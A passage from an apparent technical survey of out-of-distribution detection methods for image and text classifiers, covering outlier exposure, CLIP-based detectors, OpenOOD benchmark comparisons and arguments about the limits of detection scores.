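L = average of −log p_y(x) + λ × average of −(1/K) × (log p_1(x') + … + log p_K(x'))

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, 1/K. With three classes, a uniform prediction on an outlier gives a loss of log 3, or about 1.1, while probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give about 3.1. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. After training, the detector still uses the maximum softmax probability as its score.

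The outliers for the CIFAR and SVHN classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web images. For Tiny ImageNet and Places365 (a collection of scene photographs), they came from the roughly 21,000 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-1K. For the text classifiers, they were sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives the average AUROC in percent over OOD test sets separate from the training outliers.

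| Training data (ID) | Maximum softmax | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 82.7 | 97.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector caught 95% of outliers fell from 34.9% to 9.5%.

The sample outliers don't have to closely resemble the test images. The house-number classifier became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs, even though its training outliers were all natural photographs. This partly answers the objection that no one can collect every kind of outlier.

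But the outlier sample has to be varied. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when the only outliers were CIFAR-10's ten classes. Hendrycks and colleagues also exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from CIFAR-100. Its average AUPR was 78.5% with ten outlier classes and 85.1% with 30, and adding more made little difference. Artificial outliers worked less well. When the outliers were familiar images with added noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

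Hendrycks and colleagues' training outliers may have shared some classes with their test sets. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the cleaner outliers from the revised OpenOOD benchmark. They compared a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way with one trained with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six semantic-shift test sets, but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very different from the natural photographs used as outliers.

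Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure reduced accuracy by over 10% under covariate shift. The tests included blurred and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images and photographs of the same classes from other collections. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images can evidently make it worse at recognising known classes when they look slightly different.

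Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell too. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen λ to keep the effect on ordinary accuracy negligible. They mostly added outliers during short fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues trained with them for 100 epochs, so the size of the drop may depend on the training schedule. Anyone using the method should measure accuracy on shifted images as well as detection.

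### Energy fine-tuning and an extra class

Liu and colleagues used sample outliers to train the energy score directly. Since ordinary training doesn't fix the level of the logits, energy fine-tuning adds a penalty for low scores on familiar images and high scores on outliers. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, sets out the loss in terms of energy. In terms of the score S, which is minus the energy, the penalty is

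average of max(0, a − S(x))² + average of max(0, S(x') − b)²

where x is an ID image, x' is an outlier, and a is larger than b. The two margins, a and b, set a minimum score for familiar images and a maximum for outliers. With a = 20 and b = 5, a familiar image that scores 17 adds a penalty of 9, as does an outlier that scores 8. An outlier that scores 3 adds nothing, so training has no reason to push it down further.

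Fine-tuning reduced the average FPR95 of the ordinary energy score from 33.0% to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100, where the detector still accepted almost half of the outliers. The margins need tuning, and requiring too high a score for familiar images made the results worse.

A more direct use of sample outliers is to train the classifier with an extra class for "unknown". Hendrycks and colleagues tried this and found it less effective than training the classifier to give the ordinary classes nearly equal probabilities on the outliers.

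Li and colleagues tested how well an extra class generalises. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown", and tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues conclude that an extra class works only when the training outliers are very similar to those that appear later. But their test was severe, because they used only two outlier classes and variety mattered a lot in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments. A network trained on hundreds of outlier classes might do much better.

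### Detectors that use class names

Researchers can use vision-language models to build a detector from words alone. The best known, CLIP, has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Its developers trained both on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "this is a photo of a dog" and picking the closest.

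Like any classifier, CLIP then has to choose something from the list. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed Maximum Concept Matching (MCM) to detect images that match nothing on it. If s_i is the cosine similarity between the image and the phrase for class i, the score is

S(x) = max_i exp(s_i/τ) / (exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ))

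where τ is a temperature, which Ming and colleagues set to 1. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, and for one image they are often close together. The score is then approximately (1/K) × (1 + s_max − s_mean), the same form that ODIN takes at a high temperature. If two images both have a top similarity of 0.28, but the other classes average 0.15 for one and 0.25 for the other, the first gets the higher score.

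MCM needs no ID images for training, only the class names. With the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, its AUROC averaged 91.5% across four OOD sets of plants, scenes and textures. The task was much easier with fewer or more specialised classes. At the usual threshold, MCM accepted fewer than 0.1% of the OOD images when the known classes were car models, and 32.6% when they were 100 ImageNet classes.

*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegLabel, a detector that takes many "negative labels", words for things outside the known classes, from word databases. It checks whether an image matches the known class names better than these labels. If the known classes are dogs and cats, a photograph of an okapi may match "okapi" or "giraffe" much better than "dog" or "cat". The negative labels act like an extra class for unknown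 inputs, but adding one requires no pictures and no retraining.

*NegAS* (2026) extends the idea to object detection, where a model must locate and name each object in an image. It uses a language model to generate candidate negative labels and keeps those with the lowest minimum similarity to the known class names. Taken literally, this rule could keep "puppy" as a negative label when the known classes are "dog" and "bridge", because "puppy" has a very low similarity to "bridge".

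CLIP's image network can also detect out-of-distribution inputs without using text. Müller and Hein tested a large version fine-tuned to classify ImageNet images. Its average FPR95 was 32.0% with the maximum softmax and 22.0% with Mahalanobis++, one of the better results among the 44 networks they tested.

### Whether the unseen classes are unseen

CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, which probably include many of the objects that benchmarks treat as unknown. Ming and colleagues therefore define an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes in the current task, whatever the model saw in pretraining. That is reasonable for a system that has to sort photographs of dogs and cats and reject the rest. But a model that rejects an okapi may have seen okapis in pretraining, so this result doesn't show that it can detect a kind of object it has never encountered.

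Pretraining on test classes can raise detection scores considerably. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks on ImageNet-OOD, a test set drawn from ImageNet-21K classes that don't overlap with ImageNet-1K. Among the most accurate networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes the test images and their labels, had a much higher AUROC than others with nearly the same accuracy.

Müller and Hein's results show a similar gap on NINCO. A large ConvNeXtV2 network pretrained on ImageNet-21K had an FPR95 of 18.4% with Mahalanobis++, the lowest they found on that set. The same architecture without that pretraining had an FPR95 of 43.0%, although its ImageNet accuracy was only about two points lower. The broader training may have produced better features, or it may have included classes like those in the test. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need test objects known to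 be absent from the pretraining data, which is hard to establish for hundreds of millions of web images.

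## How the methods compare in 2026 and why they fail

Most of the results so far come from papers that chose their own networks, settings and test sets, so their figures are hard to compare. OpenOOD v1.5 (Zhang et al., released in 2023 and revised in 2024) tested about 40 methods under the same rules, and later papers still use its figures as a reference.

### Results on a common benchmark

The table gives average AUROC in percent for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. It includes one new detector, ASH, which sets the smaller values in the feature vector to zero, rescales the rest and usually computes the energy score from the result.

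| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | not tested | not tested |

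ASH was the best of these on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10, where it scored almost 13 points below the maximum softmax on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues found that no method was consistently best across their four training sets.

On ImageNet-1K, detectors differed widely on far-OOD images but only slightly on near-OOD images. Apart from the Mahalanobis distance, every near-OOD score in the table lies between 74.8% and 78.2%. Mislabelled test images explain part of this, since they limit even a perfect detector to about 79% on SSB-hard. Averaging that with a perfect score on NINCO gives a near-OOD ceiling of about 90%, still far above the best result.

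Benchmarks also normally count some images as ID that belong to none of the ID classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) collects 655 such images from ImageNet's validation set, and tests with 21 post-hoc detectors confirmed that they are very hard to detect. They make up 1.3% of the 50,000 validation images. The usual threshold rejects 5% of the images counted as ID, so with a perfect detector, these 655 would be about a quarter of those rejected.

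Outlier exposure had the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-10, at 94.8% compared with 88.0% for the maximum softmax. On CIFAR-100, it raised the near-OOD figure from 80.3% to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success there to the training outliers, which resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets. With ImageNet-200 as training data, it gained only 1.5 points on near-OOD images and lost 1.1 on far-OOD images.

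Changing the classifier's training can help more than changing the score. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%, the highest in the benchmark.

All of these figures leave out covariate shift. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs of the known classes to the ID test images, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10%. For the maximum softmax method, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. A detector that scores well on the standard test may therefore reject many images that the classifier should handle.

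The supplement to *RankOOD*, a CVPR 2026 paper, lists results for 35 methods, including its own. Most of the older figures are identical to OpenOOD's. RankOOD trains a classifier to rank all its classes in a fixed order for each kind of image. For a cat photograph, it might have to rank "dog" second and "truck" last. Unfamiliar images are less likely to produce the learned order.

RankOOD had an average AUROC of 85.4% on the near-OOD tests for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (labeled TinyImageNet in the supplement). This was the highest of any method that didn't train on outliers, but only 1.5 points above the maximum softmax, which dates from 2016. Outlier exposure, from 2018, reached 89.3%. Generalized ODIN, from 2020, had the best average on far-OOD images at 91.2%, compared with 86.2% for the maximum softmax.

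### Whether better classifiers are better detectors

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at rejecting unknown ones, and suggested that a good ordinary classifier might be enough for open-set recognition. The transformers in OpenOOD already cast doubt on this, since they were about five points more accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K but showed no clear advantage in detection.

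Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested whether more accurate networks are better at detecting OOD inputs. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, using eight OOD test sets. Up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of about 76%, more accurate networks tended to detect better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, detection tended to decline very slightly as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.08.

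Most of the less accurate networks had been trained to resist adversarial images. That training also narrows the gaps between logits, so it may account for some of the apparent effect of accuracy. But Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 54 networks with varied architectures. The AUROC of the maximum softmax rose almost linearly with accuracy among the weaker networks and varied widely among those above about 75% accuracy.

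Accuracy helps partly because a more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer ID images, which the maximum softmax separates poorly from OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues report that its AUROC was 90.7% for separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images, but 67.7% for separating them from misclassified ones. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics of activations from many layers, scored 89.7% in both cases.

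Gains in accuracy beyond 76% came partly from techniques such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images. Krumpl and colleagues found that these techniques compress the features and narrow the range of the top logits, so ID and OOD images overlap more. Detectors that rely on particular activation patterns degrade most. ASH was the best or nearly the best detector on the original ResNet-50, which researchers usually use to develop and test such methods.

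Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much each factor contributed to the variation in AUROC. The type of OOD data explained 34% of it, and the pairing of detector and network explained another 21%, more than either the detector or the network did alone. A ranking of detectors on one network may therefore not hold on another.

Rankings also differ between studies. GRAM had the second-best average rank among the 21 detectors that Krumpl and colleagues compared, but in OpenOOD it was one of the weakest on ImageNet-1K, scoring 61.7% on near-OOD images and 79.7% on far-OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues' newer study included handwritten digits, clothing and synthetic images, which may suit GRAM better, and the two studies may have configured it differently.

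### Choosing a detector for a particular network

If the best detector depends on the network, measuring the network might help to choose one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tried this with 22 detectors in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They used CLIP to measure how far each OOD set was from the training data and grouped the sets into near, mid and far.

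For convolutional networks, energy and maximum-logit scores did best on near shifts. Detectors based on the geometry of the features, such as those that measure the distance to a decision boundary, became more competitive on larger shifts. For fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading detectors mostly measured how much of a feature vector cannot be reconstructed from the main directions of variation in the training data.

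This geometry is called neural collapse. Late in training, the feature vectors of each class tend to gather tightly around their mean, and the class means spread out evenly and line up with the weights of the final layer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used training data to compute eight measures of the extent of neural collapse in each network. Detectors tended to rank in a similar order on networks with similar measurements.

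They then trained a simple model to predict from these eight numbers which detectors would be competitive. They trained it on results from one convolutional architecture, VGG-13, and applied it to another, ResNet-18, without any OOD data for the new network. They scored each choice by its regret, which is how much the chosen detector's error exceeded that of the best of all 22.

| Size of shift | Best fixed detector | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
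|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the predictions cut regret by 55% on near shifts, 75% on mid shifts and 80% on far shifts. The practical benefit is smaller, because the model predicts a shortlist of about eight detectors and the score counts only the best of them. Someone without OOD data wouldn't know which one that was. A random shortlist of the same length gets much of the same improvement.

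The predictions also worked only between similar networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, a random shortlist had about the same regret as the predicted one. Normalising features helped in the ImageNet tests. Mahalanobis++, which normalises them, was the best detector in 34% of comparisons, and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance was best in 6%.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

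Li and colleagues argue that no choice of score can fix the underlying problem. A classifier is trained to separate its known classes, and nothing in that training makes it learn what would set an unknown class apart. Feature-based detectors measure how unusual an image's features are, and logit-based detectors measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known class to choose. Neither measures the probability that the image comes from a different distribution.

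In their simplest example, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then gave it photographs of dogs. The network hadn't been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, and the feature vectors of the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. This is close to a worst case because a network trained on only three classes can learn far fewer features than one that must separate a thousand.

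Logit-based detectors also do poorly on ambiguous images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a coffee mug. The classifier may be unsure which label to give, although nothing shown is unfamiliar. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the known-class images, the detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of about 60%.

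The opposite error is high confidence on an unfamiliar image. Their main example is the "striped" category in Textures, on which logit-based detectors did little better than chance. This evidence is weaker because the stripes often belong to zebras, a known class, so high confidence on those images may be justified.

Averaging the predictions of several networks, or of many plausible versions of one network, doesn't solve the problem either. This approach relies on the networks disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs, but they tend to disagree less as the training set grows, even though those inputs are as different as before. Li and colleagues tested a Bayesian version on a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, and detection got worse as they added training data.

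### How much error is unavoidable

To estimate how much error any detector must make, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the feature vectors of both ID and OOD images, and tested it on new images from the same sources. A real detector has no such access to the outliers it will face. The largest network they tried was a version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. Even with its features, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect, and they call this error irreducible.

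That conclusion is too strong, because a linear classifier can't use all the information in the features. Suppose a single feature equals −1 for one known class, 1 for another and 0 for an unknown class. If the two known classes are equally common, any linear score places half of the ID images above the unknown class and half below it, which gives an AUROC of 50%. The distance to the nearest class mean separates the known classes from the unknown one perfectly. A detector could therefore have a lower error than the oracle, although none of the six that Li and colleagues compared with it did.

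A different experiment supports their argument without relying on the oracle. They computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given OOD set, which raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average across four networks. But the best directions differed between sets. For a small vision transformer, the directions that improved detection on ImageNet-OOD made it worse on Textures and iNaturalist. We can't be sure which features to use without knowing which outliers will appear. This fits the finding that the best detector changes with the type of shift.

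Some apparent failures come from the benchmark rather than the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test whose OOD set included a class the model had been trained on. The AUROC was 32.6%, much worse than guessing, and rose to 91.1% without that class.

Li and colleagues' results rule out a detector that works for every possible outlier, but detectors can still be useful for particular kinds. ASH, for example, scores 95.7% on far-OOD images. Broader pretraining also helps substantially, though the maximum softmax still misses more than half of the outliers in ImageNet-OOD. At the usual threshold, it accepted 77.4% of them with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 network.

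### Why density models don't avoid the problem

Another approach is to ignore the class labels, model the density p_id(x) of the training inputs, and flag any input whose density is low. This can fail because the best score is the ratio p_id(x)/p_ood(x), and p_id(x) alone doesn't determine how inputs rank by that ratio.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The log ratio of ID to OOD density is 2 − 2x. At x = −3, the ID density is 1/90 of its peak, so a density model would probably flag the point as OOD. But the point is e⁸, or about 3,000, times more likely under the ID distribution than under the OOD one. At x = 1.5, the ID density is 29 times higher than at −3, but the point is 2.7 times more likely under the OOD distribution.

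In this example, a perfect model of the ID density would have an AUROC of 85.5%. Using −x as the score gives 92.1%, the best possible result, but choosing that score requires knowing that the outliers lie to the right.

Density also depends on distinctions that may not matter. Suppose half of the training photographs show 1,000 breeds of dog and the other half show ten breeds of cat, with the breeds within each half equally common. A model that learns these frequencies will treat each dog breed as 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A detector based on this model may flag dogs, even though they make up half of the training data.

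Experiments with real images show the same conflict between modelling the training data well and detecting outliers. Li and colleagues took the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaced its covariance with one that has equal variance in every direction. As they did so, the model fit the ID features steadily worse, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily rose.

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. One trained on ImageNet often reconstructed noisy pictures from Textures accurately without having trained on them, so its reconstruction error was useless for detecting that set. The error worked reasonably well for detecting the plants in iNaturalist.

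### Text and control tasks

The same scores can fail on text. Li and colleagues used a BART language model trained on sentence pairs from Multi-NLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Multi-NLI covers genres such as fiction and conversation. For OOD data they used SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia.

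With a threshold that accepted 95% of ID pairs from Multi-NLI, four logit-based detectors accepted 95.0% to 95.7% of SNLI pairs, which is no better than guessing. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so this is mainly a covariate shift, and accepting the pairs may be right. QNLI is a fairer test because it has a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The detectors accepted 82.6% to 88.4% of its pairs.

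Models that generate text pose a different problem because they produce a sequence of words instead of choosing from a short list of classes. For example, a model trained to summarise news articles might be given a recipe (*AP-OOD*, 2026). The AP-OOD detector combines information from individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of relying on a classifier's output, and it improved detection in summarisation and translation.

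In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of each next token as a classification over the model's vocabulary. This lets them adapt OOD scores to detect false statements in a model's reasoning, using a single generated answer and no extra training. They report strong detection accuracy on reasoning tasks. But a model can also make mistakes on familiar questions, so this task is partly misclassification detection, and success at it doesn't show that the scores can detect unfamiliar inputs.

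*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors for agents that act over time, using nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. The best AUROC for each fault ranged from 99.9% for noisy sensors to 63.6% for a fault that changed the effect of firing the main engine.
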